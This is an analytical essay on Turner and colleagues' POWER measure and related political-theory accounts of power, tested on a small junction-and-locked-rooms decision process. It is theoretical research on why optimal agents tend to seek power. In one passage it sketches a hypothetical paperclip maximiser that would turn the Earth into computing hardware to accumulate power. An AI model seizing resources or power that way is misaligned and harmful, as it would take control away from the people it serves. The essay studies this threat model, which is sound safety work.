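# Potential and exercised power in goal-based measures of power

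## Ability, exercise and a test case with two locked rooms

Power, broadly, is the capacity to bring about effects or to prevent them. Political theorists have argued over its definition since at least the seventeenth century, and political scientists have tried to quantify it since the 1950s. More recently, researchers who study artificial agents have proposed measures, some of which rate an agent by how well it could achieve a wide range of goals, whatever its actual goal is. On this view, money counts as power because it helps with almost anything its owner might want. A person in chains has little power because most goals require moving around.

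Goal-based measures are forward-looking, which causes a problem when an agent achieves its goal and closes off all its other options in the process. It helps to distinguish *potential power*, which is what an agent could bring about from its current position, whether or not it ever does, from *exercised power*, which is the control the agent has actually had over what happened.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction, J, with a room on either side, L and R. It can stay where it is, enter L or enter R. Each room locks permanently once the agent enters. The agent wants to be in R, so it goes in. Has it lost power by doing so?

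One could say that the agent lost power, because before the door closed it could have ended up in any of three places, and now there is only one. It is about as plausible to say that it did not, because it wanted to be in R and is there, and getting what it wanted doesn't seem like a loss of power. A third answer rejects the choice between losing power and using it. On this view power is a stock, and the agent used it by going through the door, just as someone who buys a house no longer has the money because they spent it.

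### The junction as a decision process

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step, lets us compare these answers numerically. The model has *states* (here J, L and R) and *actions* (stay, enter L, enter R). A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and at every step the agent collects the number for the state it occupies. A *discount rate*, 0.9 throughout, shrinks later rewards, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The *optimal value* of a state is the greatest discounted total the agent could collect starting from there. An *absorbing state* is one that no action leads out of. L and R are absorbing, but J is not, even though the agent may stay there indefinitely.

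The values are easy to work out. An agent shut in a room that pays *r* at every step collects *r* + 0.9*r* + 0.81*r* and so on, which adds up to 10*r*. At J the agent collects J's own reward now and then has the best of the three continuations, starting one step later, so:

- V(L) = 10 × r(L)
- V(R) = 10 × r(R)
- V(J) = r(J) + 9 × the largest of r(J), r(L) and r(R)

A reward function represents a goal. To study many goals at once, one can draw reward functions at random. The simplest way is to draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution (*i.i.d.*, short for independent and identically distributed). For example, drawing uniformly between 0 and 1 might give 0.2 for J, 0.7 for L and 0.5 for R. The optimal values are then 6.5 at J, 7 in L and 5 in R, so an agent with that goal is better off at the junction than in R.

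"The agent wants to be in R" is also ambiguous. It could describe a *maintenance goal*, which gives a reward at every step while a condition holds, or an *achievement goal*, which gives a reward only once, when the agent first meets the condition. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses reward functions that assign rewards to states. One of its simplest examples gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere. The best policy is to go to that state and stay, so this is a maintenance goal. This format cannot express an achievement goal for a room with no exit, because the agent keeps receiving the reward for as long as it is in the room. A small change fixes this by splitting R into the agent's first step there, which gives a reward of 1, and all later steps, which give 0.

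| Goal | Optimal value at J | Optimal value in L | Optimal value in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at J (maintenance) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Be in L (maintenance) | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Be in R (maintenance) | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Get into R (achievement) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 on arrival, 0 from the next step |

For an agent with the maintenance goal, entering R raises the value of its own goal from 9 to 10. This gain is just one step of discounting, since the value at J already included the reward from being in R. The agent's values for the other two maintenance goals fall to 0. With the achievement goal, an agent has an optimal value of 0 one step after it succeeds. An agent that entered L by mistake and will never reach R has the same value, because optimal value counts only future reward.

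Rob Miles raised a related worry after a talk by Alexander Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout. Miles asked whether someone in a box who has a good plan for getting out already has the power they would have outside. Turner called this the big issue with treating power as optimal value. He answered that an agent with consistent beliefs need not expect its power to grow, and that it sees itself gain or lose power when events surprise it. This answer fits the step from 9 to 10 well enough. It fits the other goals less well, because the agent at J foresees the drop to zero perfectly and goes ahead anyway.

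### Having a power and using it

In the chapter of *Leviathan* called *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Some of these means are natural, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Others, such as riches, reputation and friends, are instrumental, meaning that people acquire them and then use them to acquire more.

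How the definition applies to the locked room depends on the agent's goal. If the agent only wanted to get into R, it already has the good it wanted, and there is nothing left to obtain. If it wants to stay in R, that good is still in the future, but the agent needs no means to obtain it because the lock already guarantees it. The word "apparent" also matters, because if L comes to look better tomorrow, the agent has no present means of getting there.

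Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, wanted to define power in a way that made it measurable. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he proposed that one person, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can get B to do a thing that B would not have done anyway. The amount of power is the probability that B does it if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A does not act. In one of his examples, a student named Jones has about a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so the professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98. Dahl used the term "base of power" for whatever A draws on, such as the right to fail students or a president's patronage, and he described the base as inert until somebody exploits it.

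Dahl restricted power to relations among people, so only his arithmetic applies to the junction. At J, the chance that the agent is in R one step later is 1 if it enters and 0 if it does not, a difference of 1. Once inside, it is in R whatever it does, so the difference is 0. Dahl's formula therefore supports the view that the agent has lost power, including its power over being in R.

This doesn't fit well with Dahl's reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) distinguishes definitions of power as an exercise from definitions of power as a capacity, and puts Dahl in the first group and Hobbes in the second. The objection to equating power with its exercise has a history in philosophy. David Hume called the distinction between a power and its exercise "entirely frivolous", although, as *Hume's Uses of the Power/Exercise Distinction* (2016)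 points out, his account of the passions then seemed to need something very like it. Anthony Kenny used Hume as the model of the mistake of reducing a power to its exercise, and René Descartes as the model of another mistake. Descartes had tried to identify the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties, and Kenny called whatever underlies a power in this way its vehicle.

Lukes (2005), in *Power*, the enlarged second edition of a book first published in 1974, applies both charges to social science. He argues that those who equate power with winning recorded decisions, including Dahl, commit the "exercise fallacy", and that those who equate it with wealth or weapons commit the "vehicle fallacy". His example of the second is the United States, which had military superiority in Vietnam but did not get its way there. Lukes takes power to be a potentiality that may never become actual,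 having changed his mind since the 1974 text, which dealt entirely with the exercise of power. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the concept of power*, a review of the second edition, welcomed the admission but thought it undermined the original book's argument.

Whether Dahl equates power with its exercise depends on which of his works one reads. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, points out that two of the best-known critics, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, never cited the 1957 article. They criticized one of six working measures in Dahl's later study of New Haven, the one that counted successful proposals and vetoes. The wording of the 1957 definition supports Baldwin, since it refers to what A *can* get B to do. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, even objects that the definition is circular because "can" already means "has the power to".

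The charge applies more directly to the attempt by Dahl and two colleagues to rank 34 American senators by influence. Nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before a vote, so the researchers took each senator's recorded vote as the sign of his earlier efforts. But a recorded vote is either for or against, so it never shows a senator doing nothing, and the definition depended on the difference between acting and doing nothing. Dahl acknowledged that the concept had changed during the research.

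A similar observer at the junction would wrongly conclude that an agent that has always stood at J has no power to enter anything, because it has never done so. The observer would also credit the agent in R with a power it no longer has, because that agent's record is perfect.

### Morriss's argument, tried on the locked room

Peter Morriss, whose 1987 book on power supplied the label "exercise fallacy", asked what people need the concept for. Lukes reports three answers. People want to know who could help or harm them, which is why the powerful in any society must include those the CIA would want to bribe. They want to settle responsibility, since you can deny it by showing that you could not have done something. And they want to judge societies by asking whether citizens have the power to meet their own needs or are free from the power of others. A briber pays for what an official could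 do next, and a critic of a society cares about what its members are able to do. Past actions are evidence of what people can do. People also look at past actions when they praise and blame, and Morriss held that we praise and blame people for their actions and omissions, never for their powers.

For practical purposes, anyone who needs something done in L has reason to approach the agent at J and none to approach the agent in R. Responsibility depends on the time being considered. The agent in R has an excuse for anything that happens in L from now on, because it can't get there, but it has no such excuse for being in R, since it could have stayed out. An account of who is answerable for the outcome therefore has to refer both to exercised power and to the potential power the agent had when it chose. A critic of the arrangement would have to admit that the agent's wants are met, but could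 still object that they are met only as long as it keeps wanting the same thing.

Morriss also separated ability from *ableness*. Ability is roughly what an agent can do when conditions allow, and ableness is what it can do in its actual conditions. The agent in R still has the ability to walk through open doors, but it has lost the ableness because no door is open. Measuring the agent's power by its legs would commit the vehicle fallacy. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that counting resources is no fallacy if they are counted relationally, as the power of money depends on how much everyone else has. Relative to the available exits, the agent's legs give it no power in R, so counting resources this way agrees with measuring ableness.

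On Morriss's position, the agent had a power at J, exercised it by going in, and now lacks it. This is not paradoxical, and it does not depend on whether the agent's wishes are satisfied.

The case does strain the distinction between a power and its exercise in one respect. Parietti's example of a power is the capacity to play music, which shows itself only in playing but is not the same thing as playing. A pianist who performs tonight can perform again tomorrow, and the professor who threatens Jones can threaten the next student. Abilities like these can be reported separately from their exercise because using them leaves them intact. But going into R uses up the power that made it possible, so someone who reports only the remaining potential will describe a successful agent exactly as they would describe one whose door slammed by accident.

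*Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) accommodates both columns. It takes the core of an agent's power to be the capacity to obtain what it might want, and gives a forward-looking test and a backward-looking one. The forward-looking test is whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. At J, all three places pass. In R, only R passes, because it comes about whatever the agent favours. The backward-looking test is whether the agent did favour the outcome. To count as a deliberate exercise of power, the outcome must also have come about through the agent's intentional action, and the agent's favouring it must help to explain what the agent intended. The agent that walked into R meets all these conditions. An agent that was pushed into R and was delighted to be there does not, because it did not bring the outcome about.

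Turner and colleagues favor ability, citing the dispositional view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, averages optimal value over many reward functions after subtracting the reward for the current state. If the rewards are i.i.d., that average gives R no more weight than L or J, even though the agent has just shown which of the three it prefers.

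## Average optimal value and the subtraction of current reward

POWER is a corrected version of a simpler quantity, average optimal value, which is a state's optimal value averaged over a distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues connect average optimal value to the dispositional view of power by reasoning that optimal value under one reward function measures the agent's ability to achieve that goal, so the average measures its ability to achieve a range of goals. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, takes its wording of the dispositional view from Faridun Sattarov's book *Power and Technology*, where power is a capacity or potential to bring about social, political or moral outcomes.

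The first step has a problem because an agent can do well by some goal without causing anything, if the reward would have come anyway. Subtracting the current reward removes only part of this unearned reward.

### From average optimal value to POWER

The optimal value of a state splits into what the agent collects now and what it can collect later. Write γ for the discount rate, r(s) for the reward in state s, and V*(s) for the optimal value of s. Then:

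V*(s) = r(s) + γ × (the best optimal value the agent can move to)

If moves have uncertain results, the last term is the best expected value. Three operations turn this into a score for one goal:

- Subtract r(s), which leaves γ times the best next value.
- Divide by γ. This undoes one step of discounting, so the clock now starts when the agent arrives at its next state.
- Multiply by 1 − γ. A reward of r at every step adds up to r/(1 − γ), so this turns a discounted total back into a reward per step.

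Averaging over reward functions, written E, gives the definition:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − r(s)]

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes the same quantity as a weighted average of future rewards. At γ = 0.9, the rewards from the next step onward have weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to 1. The reward in the starting state s has no weight.

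The result can be read as a measure of ability because the agent picks the best plan for each reward function separately, before the averaging. If the agent had to choose a plan before learning its goal, every plan would earn the mean reward in expectation under i.i.d. rewards, so being at a junction would be worth no more than being in a locked room.

Turner and colleagues corrected average optimal value for two reasons. First, it includes the reward for starting in s, and the agent does not control where it starts. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI who ran experiments with POWER on small grids, also explains the subtraction by saying that an agent should get no credit for starting in a lucky state. Second, average optimal value grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A locked room that gives an average reward of 1/2 per step has a value of 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500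 at γ = 0.999, so average optimal value has no finite value for a perfectly patient agent (γ = 1). POWER does, because it changes continuously with γ from 0 to 1.

Only the first reason supports the subtraction, because multiplying by 1 − γ alone stops the values from diverging. The subtraction matters less for a more patient agent, since one step's reward is a smaller share of the total.

### The junction under i.i.d. reward

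The junction is not one of the paper's examples, and the figures for it from here on are new calculations from the published definition. Draw the reward for each of the three places uniformly between 0 and 1. The average draw is 1/2, and the largest of three draws averages 3/4. With γ = 0.9:

- Average optimal value at J: 1/2 + 9 × 3/4 = 7.25
- Average optimal value in R: 10 × 1/2 = 5
- POWER at J: (7.25 − 0.5)/9 = 3/4
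- POWER in R: (5 − 0.5)/9 = 1/2

By either measure the agent loses by going in, and its loss of POWER is the largest possible in a three-state environment. Turner and colleagues prove that under i.i.d. reward, POWER is never below the mean reward and never above the average of the highest reward among all the states. A state has the minimum POWER only if the agent there has a single possible future, and the maximum only if the agent can reach every state in one step and stay in whichever it chooses. The agent moves from J, which meets the second condition, to R, which meets the first.

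Most states fall in between, and their POWER depends on how often the agent can choose as well as how many states it can reach. In one of the paper's small examples, the agent can stay in the first state or move to a second state, from which it must immediately return. The first state's POWER is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. If the agent could also stay in the second state, the first state's POWER would be 2/3.

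POWER can also depend on patience. In an example from the blog post, an agent can take candy at once or wait for a choice between chocolate and a hug. An agent that cares only about the next step has a POWER of 2/3 at the start, because it chooses the better of candy and waiting. For a very patient agent, POWER approaches 3/4, because it chooses the best of the three places where it could end up. At J, POWER is 3/4 for every discount rate, because all three places are at most one step away.

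Almost all of the loss of POWER at the junction comes from the lock. If the doors stayed open, an agent in R could walk back to J and reach L in two steps. POWER in R would then be about 0.738, and entering R would lower POWER by 0.012 instead of 0.25. Turner's dissertation covers the limiting case of γ = 1, where moving to a state that the agent can reach with certainty never raises POWER. If the agent can get from every state to every other, POWER is the same everywhere. For less patient agents, POWER also depends on how far away other states are. On a grid of nine cells, Harris found more POWER in the centre than in the corners, because an agent in the centre is fewer steps from everything else.

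In this version of the test case, the subtraction does not change which state ranks higher, and under i.i.d. reward it never can. The expected value of r(s) is then the same for every state, so the subtraction takes the same amount off each, and the rescaling multiplies every result by the same positive number. Early versions of the theorems assumed i.i.d. reward, so the subtraction only made the definition tidier. The final version, which Turner and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2021, defines POWER for any bounded distribution over reward functions, and in this more general setting the subtraction can change the order of the states.

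### When the subtraction changes the ranking

Suppose the agent has a maintenance goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in the goal room, which is R with probability *p* and L otherwise. An agent at J can enter the goal room in either case, so its average optimal value is 9. An agent in R has an optimal value of 10 if R is the goal room and 0 otherwise, so its average optimal value is 10*p*. POWER subtracts the average current reward, which is 0 at J and *p* in R, and divides the result by 9. This gives (9 − 0)/9 = 1 at J and (10*p* − *p*)/9 = *p* in R.

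| Probability that the goal is R | Average optimal value at J | Average optimal value in R | POWER at J | POWER in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Average optimal value is higher in R than at J exactly when *p* exceeds the discount rate, which is 0.9 here. With a discount rate of 0.5, any *p* above 0.5 would be enough. POWER is higher at J for every *p* below 1.

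At *p* = 0.95 the two rankings are therefore opposite. If R is the right room, an agent already in R collects one more reward than an agent one step away, an expected gain of 0.95. If L is the right room, the agent in R has lost everything it could have collected later, which is 9. The probability of this is 0.05, so the expected loss is 0.45. The net gain is 0.5, the difference between 9.5 and 9. POWER counts only the loss, and dividing 0.45 by 9 gives the drop from 1 to 0.95.

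As advice on where to stand when the goal is about to start paying, the unsubtracted figure is correct, because R is the better bet. As a measure of power it seems wrong to me-

 an agent that can still go to either room should not score lower than one that can no longer go anywhere.

POWER avoids this result. For any distribution of rewards over the three places, it never rises when the agent moves from J into a locked room. An agent in R can only stay there, and an agent at J can reach R in one step and then do the same. POWER is equal at J and R only if R is certain to be the best place, or tied for best, whatever goal the agent has.

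That is the case in the last row of the table. The paper allows a distribution with only one possible goal, and if the agent is certain to want R, POWER is 1 on both sides of the door. Achieving a maintenance goal that the agent is certain to have therefore doesn't reduce POWER, but POWER also doesn't reflect the rise in optimal value from 9 to 10.

However, the argument about lucky starts fits this agent poorly, because the agent walked to R and its current reward results from power it exercised one step ago. POWER is the same for this agent as for one that someone placed in R. This makes sense for a measure of potential power, but it means that the subtraction removes reward gained by exercising power as well as reward gained by luck.

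The achievement goal of getting into R gives a very different result. At J its optimal value is 0.9 and its current reward is 0, so POWER is 0.9/9 = 0.1. On arrival in R its optimal value is 1, all of it current reward, so POWER drops to 0 and stays there. Here, subtracting the current reward only makes the loss occur one step earlier.

An agent that walks into R therefore keeps all of its POWER if it has the maintenance goal and loses all of it if it has the achievement goal, even though it takes the same action and ends up behind the same locked door in both cases. The difference comes from how the modeller formalises "wants to be in R", and in many real cases it is hard to say which version is right.

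POWER at J is also much higher for the maintenance goal (1) than for the achievement goal (0.1), because a reward received once counts for only one step in an average over all future steps. In general, POWER at J for the achievement goal is 1 − γ, so it shrinks towards 0 as the agent becomes more patient. In a distribution that mixes the two kinds of goal evenly, POWER would fall only from 0.55 at J to 0.5 on arrival in R, even though the agent would have used up every achievement goal in the mixture.

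### Reward that arrives whatever the agent does

Under i.i.d. reward, an agent in the locked room has a POWER of 1/2, although its actions make no difference. It has only one possible future, so it expects the mean reward of 1/2 at every step, and the weighted average of the steps after the first is also 1/2. An agent with more than one possible future can pick the best one for each goal, so its average is higher.

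ESRogs, a reader of the blog post, objected to a passage that described the agent's control as coming from the chocolate and the hug. ESRogs wrote that the agent has no control left once it is in one of those places. Turner agreed that one could think of the control as coming from the waiting state and promised to rephrase. The formula still gives an agent stuck with the chocolate a POWER of 1/2.

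The paper treats the mean reward as the lowest level of control, most clearly in its formula for delay. Suppose an agent is in a one-way corridor that leads to the junction J and can only walk on. The agent's POWER is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.725. The first term comes from the step it cannot control, and the second from the control it will have at J.

One could reply that 1/2 is just the starting point of the scale. If rewards ran from −1 to 1, the mean would be 0, and POWER would be 0 in R and 1/2 at J. This reply works for i.i.d. reward, but it also means that ratios of POWER are meaningless, so the values 1/2 and 3/4 don't imply that the agent in R has two thirds of the power it had before.

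The reply fails once some states give more reward than others on average. In the example with two possible goals, R's entire score, *p*, is reward the agent gets whatever it does. No single shift of the scale removes this reward, because it is *p* in R, 1 − *p* in L and different again in other states. The tie between J and R at *p* = 1 also depends on it, since the agent scores 1 at J because it can get what it wants, but scores 1 in R because it will get what it wants whatever it does.

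This is hard to reconcile with the reason for subtracting the current reward, which is that the agent has no control over being in s now. An agent in a locked room also has no control over being there at any later step, so the same reason, applied consistently, would remove all of its reward and leave 0.

### A default or a worst policy as the baseline

A fuller correction would take the best the agent could do and subtract what it would get under some baseline policy. Turner and colleagues do not propose this, but an appendix to their paper, on agents that cannot find the best policy, provides most of what is needed. They point out that some policy has you choosing the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you therefore have the power to win the lottery. They propose calculating POWER with the policy the agent actually knows about instead of the optimal one.

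They illustrate this with an environment that has five end states, two of which can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER equal to the mean reward, the same as an agent locked in a room, even though all five end states are open to it. An agent that knows everything except the two hidden actions gets the average of the highest of three reward draws, and one that knows everything gets the average of the highest of five. With uniform rewards and a perfectly patient agent, these values are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6.

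This suggests subtracting the random policy's score. In the junction example with i.i.d. reward, that leaves 1/4 at J and 0 in R. Any other default policy that ignores the goal would give the same figures, because it earns the mean reward from every state. Subtracting the worst policy's score instead leaves 1/2 at J, because the smallest of three draws averages 1/4. It again leaves 0 in R.

When the goals are not i.i.d., the choice of baseline matters a good deal. With a probability of 0.95 that the goal is R, the figures are:

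| Baseline to subtract | Score at J | Score in R |
|---|---|---|
| None (POWER) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 |
| Walk into R | 0.05 | 0 |
| Choose at random at every step | 0.52 | 0 |
| The worst policy for each goal | 1 | 0 |

Every baseline gives 0 in R, since all policies have the same result there. This agrees with Dahl's subtraction, and it holds even at *p* = 1, where POWER shows no loss. The score at J, however, depends heavily on what the agent would have done by default. If the default is to walk into R, an agent that is certain to want R scores 0 at J, because it would have reached R anyway. Someone has to choose the default, and the choice isn't obvious for most agents outside a toy example.

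Using the worst policy as the baseline removes that choice but creates another problem. Suppose we add a trapdoor to R that drops the agent into a place where it gets no reward. For an agent that is certain to want R, the gap between the values of the best and worst policies rises from 0 to 1, because the agent can now leave R and get nothing. POWER stays at 1. In a sense the trapdoor adds control, since the agent now stays in R by choice. But it seems odd for a satisfied agent's power to depend on a trapdoor it has no reason to use.

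What these baselines remove is security. An agent behind a lock, with its goal guaranteed, scores the same as an agent locked in the wrong room. POWER separates the two but cannot separate a guaranteed good from one that the agent can still choose. For the narrow question of potential power, I- 

think the baselines come closer, because an agent in R can bring about nothing that would not happen anyway.

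### The agent waiting between tasks

Turner and colleagues also motivate average optimal value with a story. An agent receives a new task every so often, drawn from a known distribution. Between tasks it has a fixed period of downtime, long enough to reach any state with certainty. To maximize its long-run reward, it should spend the downtime going to the state with the highest average optimal value and wait there. Harris tells a version about a person who does not yet know what they want from life. Money, friends and useful knowledge will probably help whether they end up wanting to be a janitor, a TikTok star or the president. The blog post describes this as looking at a state from behind a "veil of ignorance" about the reward function.

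Potential power is clearly the right thing to measure in this story, because all that matters is how well placed the agent is for whatever goal comes next. The agent has already collected the reward for its last task, and nothing it did then counts towards the next one. The next goal is also unrelated to the last, so even an agent that did its previous task perfectly has no reason to stay where it finished.

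The story fits the locked rooms less well. It requires an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out absorbing states. The agent can therefore never shut itself in for good, so the story can't show what the agent would lose by doing so. Turner's dissertation also implies that, in these environments, POWER is nearly the same in every state for a very patient agent.

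A variant with a single wait does apply to the junction. In this variant, the agent chooses between J and R before it learns its only goal, and the doors lock as usual. Under i.i.d. reward, it should wait at J, where it can expect 7.25, compared with 5 in R. If the goal is R with probability 0.95, it should enter R early and collect 9.5 on average, compared with 9 for waiting.

The second result agrees with average optimal value and disagrees with POWER, so the story supports the measure without the subtraction. POWER subtracts current reward because the agent has no control over its starting state, but an agent that chooses where to wait does have that control. The agent should maximise average optimal value if rewards start when the task arrives, and POWER if they start only after its first move, because its current position then earns nothing in itself.

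The distribution of goals can also describe an observer's beliefs about what the agent wants, even if the agent itself knows. Turner and colleagues mention this use, for example for reasoning about future AI systems whose details are unknown. This use depends on reward functions fairly describing what a trained system is after, although the arithmetic of the definition does not. In a footnote, they accept that such descriptions are only sometimes accurate. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the blog post calling it technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because its picture of reward was so unrealistic.

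On this reading, an observer learns about the agent's rewards by watching where it goes. Suppose the rewards are i.i.d. and uniform, and an agent that always acts optimally walks from J into R. It would do this only if R has the highest reward. The observer should now expect the reward at R to be 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, and the reward at each of the other places to be 3/8. With these updated beliefs, POWER in R is 3/4, the same as at J.

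The fall from 3/4 to 1/2 therefore comes entirely from averaging over goals that the agent has just shown it does not have. Those goals belong in the average only if the agent might acquire them later. If there is a 20% chance that its goal will be replaced by a new random draw after it enters R, its POWER there is 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.7, so entering has reduced its POWER by 0.05.

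## A goal maximiser that gathers power and then spends it

An agent at the junction already has as much POWER as its small world allows, so entering a room can only reduce it. Most agents that get what they want first had to put themselves in a position to obtain it, by earning money, learning things or making allies, so their loss of power at the end follows earlier gains. Harris gave a similar account in a comment on a post about the grid experiments, replying to a reader who doubted that power consists in having options.

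### The reader's cases and a two-phase reply

One of the reader's cases was a used-car sale. Buyer and seller would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000. The buyer publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, and if the seller can verify that the commitment is real, the seller's best move is to accept. The buyer then gets the lowest price in the range by giving up the option to pay more.

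The reader also asked whether anyone could gain power over a lifetime if power means having options. Life is finite and every decision rules something out, so on that definition babies should have more power than adults.

The last case concerned averaging over goals. A paperclip maximiser, Nick Bostrom's stock example of an AI with an arbitrary goal, might be designed in a way that makes it nearly useless for anything except making paperclips. Most people would still call it powerful if it were far more capable than humans.

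Harris agreed about the babies, thought the car depended on context, and answered the paperclip case by describing two phases. In the first, the maximiser accumulates POWER. It might turn the Earth into computing hardware, which is a high-POWER state because a maximiser of thumbtacks, safety pins or pencils would want the same thing. In the second, it spends this POWER on paperclips. Different maximisers now push the world in different directions, and the closer each one gets to its end state, the less it could do if its goal changed. A pure maximiser of anything should therefore finish with zero POWER.

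Harris called the story hypothetical and proposed testing it by letting an agent run through an environment, calculating POWER at each state it visits, and checking whether POWER rises and then falls.

This reply doesn't quite address the reader's point. The reader had in mind an agent that is bad at pursuing other goals, but the reply describes one that is no longer in a position to pursue them. POWER can't distinguish the two cases, because it assumes the best policy for every goal, whatever agent is in the state. The variant for agents that cannot find the best policy does distinguish them, but its result would hardly satisfy the reader. Under i.i.d. rewards, an agent that makes paperclips regardless of the goal it is scored on gets the same score as an agent in a locked room, no matter how good it is at making paperclips.

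### POWER along a corridor

The proposed test needs no computer if the environment is small enough. Put a one-way corridor of five cells before the junction J, so that the agent walks one cell per step and has no choice until it arrives. The last cell is the one whose POWER came to 0.725 earlier. For *n* forced steps from s to s′, the delay formula of Turner and colleagues gives, under i.i.d. reward:

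POWER(s) = (1 − γⁿ) × mean reward + γⁿ × POWER(s′)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards uniform between 0 and 1, POWER in the five cells is 0.648, 0.664, 0.682, 0.703 and 0.725. It reaches 0.75 at the junction and drops to 0.5 when the agent enters a room. POWER therefore rises by 0.102 over five steps, then falls by 0.25 in a single step.

The end value is POWER's minimum, which is 0.5 here, so "zero POWER" is better read as "the least POWER possible".

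Even then, the prediction fails for a third of the goals. J is as likely as either room to have the highest reward, and an agent whose reward is highest at J walks up the corridor and stays there, with its POWER still at 0.75. Averaged over all goals, final POWER is about 0.583. A maximiser spends all its power only if the best state for its goal is one it can't leave. A paperclip maximiser that had to keep defending its paperclips would need to retain some means of doing so, and those means would probably be useful for other goals too.

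It is also doubtful whether the agent accumulates anything in the corridor. It picks up no tools and learns nothing, and its POWER rises only because the choice at the end is getting closer. If it instead spent the five steps working for a key that opens both rooms, and could do nothing else in the meantime, the figures would be exactly the same. POWER therefore does not distinguish five steps of work or training from five steps of waiting.

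The size of the rise depends on how patient the agent is:

| Position | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Limit as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the corridor | 0.508 | 0.648 | 0.738 | 0.75 |
| Last cell before J | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.75 |
| Junction J | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Locked room | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last column the first phase has disappeared, and only the spending is left.

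### A patient agent's POWER can only fall

A fully patient agent never gains POWER by moving, whether in the corridor or elsewhere. A 2020 version of Turner and colleagues' paper gives a short proof for environments without chance events. The value of a state to a fully patient agent depends only on the best average reward of any cycle it can reach from there, where a cycle is a loop of states that it can repeat forever. (Staying put is a loop of one.) If the agent can travel from s to s′, then from s it can also reach every cycle available at s′, and the rewards along the way don't affect its long-run average. So s is at least as good as s′ for every reward function, and therefore on average over reward functions.

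Turner and colleagues also show that POWER falls exactly when the agent loses access to a cycle, so walking up the corridor doesn't change it, but entering a room lowers it.

This largely supports the reader's point about babies. A baby could grow up to do whatever an adult can do, and a patient agent gives no weight to the years in between. Harris suggested testing the point with an inescapable death state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns. If the agent chooses freely among three places on each remaining turn and then dies, its POWER at γ = 0.9 is 0.749 with 50 turns left, 0.663 with ten left, 0.525 with one left and 0.5 when it is dead. An agent starting a childhood of five forced steps has a POWER of 0.647, so POWER is highest in early adulthood.

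For a fully patient agent, everyone in the same world scores 0.5, living or dead, because a finite life has no weight in an endless future. Babies score strictly higher only if people's actions leave the world in one of several lasting states. Turner and colleagues model the video game Pac-Man this way, with a game-over state that shows the final configuration. A player who has just started can still reach final configurations that a player near the end cannot.

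The exception is when an agent gets lucky. Suppose a forced step is equally likely to lead to J or to a sealed cell. Before the step, a fully patient agent has a POWER of 0.625. Afterwards it has 0.75 at J or 0.5 in the cell, so the average is still 0.625. This fits Turner's answer to Rob Miles that an agent sees itself gain or lose power when events surprise it.

POWER is therefore a poor measure of growth in ability. People ordinarily distinguish being able to speak French from being able to learn it. In the limit as γ approaches 1, POWER counts everything an agent could learn as if the agent had already learned it, so learning adds nothing. At lower values of γ, learning does raise POWER, but only by shortening the wait, and the modeller has to decide how much waiting matters. With γ close to 0, POWER depends only on what the agent can do in the next step. It is then about 0.5 throughout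 the corridor and jumps to 0.75 at J, which is closer to what most people mean by acquiring an ability.

The variant for agents with limited knowledge does better here. Its example has five end states, two on the left and three on the right, including both hidden ones. For a fully patient agent and uniform rewards, ordinary POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that has not found the actions that lead to the hidden states also scores 2/3 on the left, but only 1/2 on the right. Once it finds them, its score on the right rises to 3/4 even though it hasn't moved, and patience does not cancel this gain.

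### Committing to a price

The theorem also applies to the car buyer if the seller's responses are a fixed part of the environment. A buyer who can still make the commitment can reach every outcome a committed buyer can, and can also pay $9,000. Making the commitment therefore cannot raise a patient buyer's POWER, and lowers it if any goal in the average favours a higher price, such as wanting the seller to do well.

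The buyer is still better off. If haggling would have ended at $7,500, the commitment saves the buyer $2,500. But this is a gain for the buyer's actual goal. In terms of the two-phase story, the buyer had some power over the seller and spent it.

Harris found something similar in experiments with two agents on a grid. When the agents were far-sighted enough, one could benefit from being able to shut the other into a dead-end corridor. But to do so, it had to stand at the mouth of the corridor and give up its own options, and in that layout its POWER was higher if it kept them. Harris concluded that being able to commit is valuable, but whether following through is valuable depends on the context.

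Committing can still count as seeking power in one sense. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The agent's current POWER is not part of the comparison. If waiting would let the seller commit to $10,000 first, the buyer may keep more POWER by committing now. In a deterministic world, a patient agent can "gather power" only in the sense of losing less of it than it might have.

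### When gathering POWER is a detour

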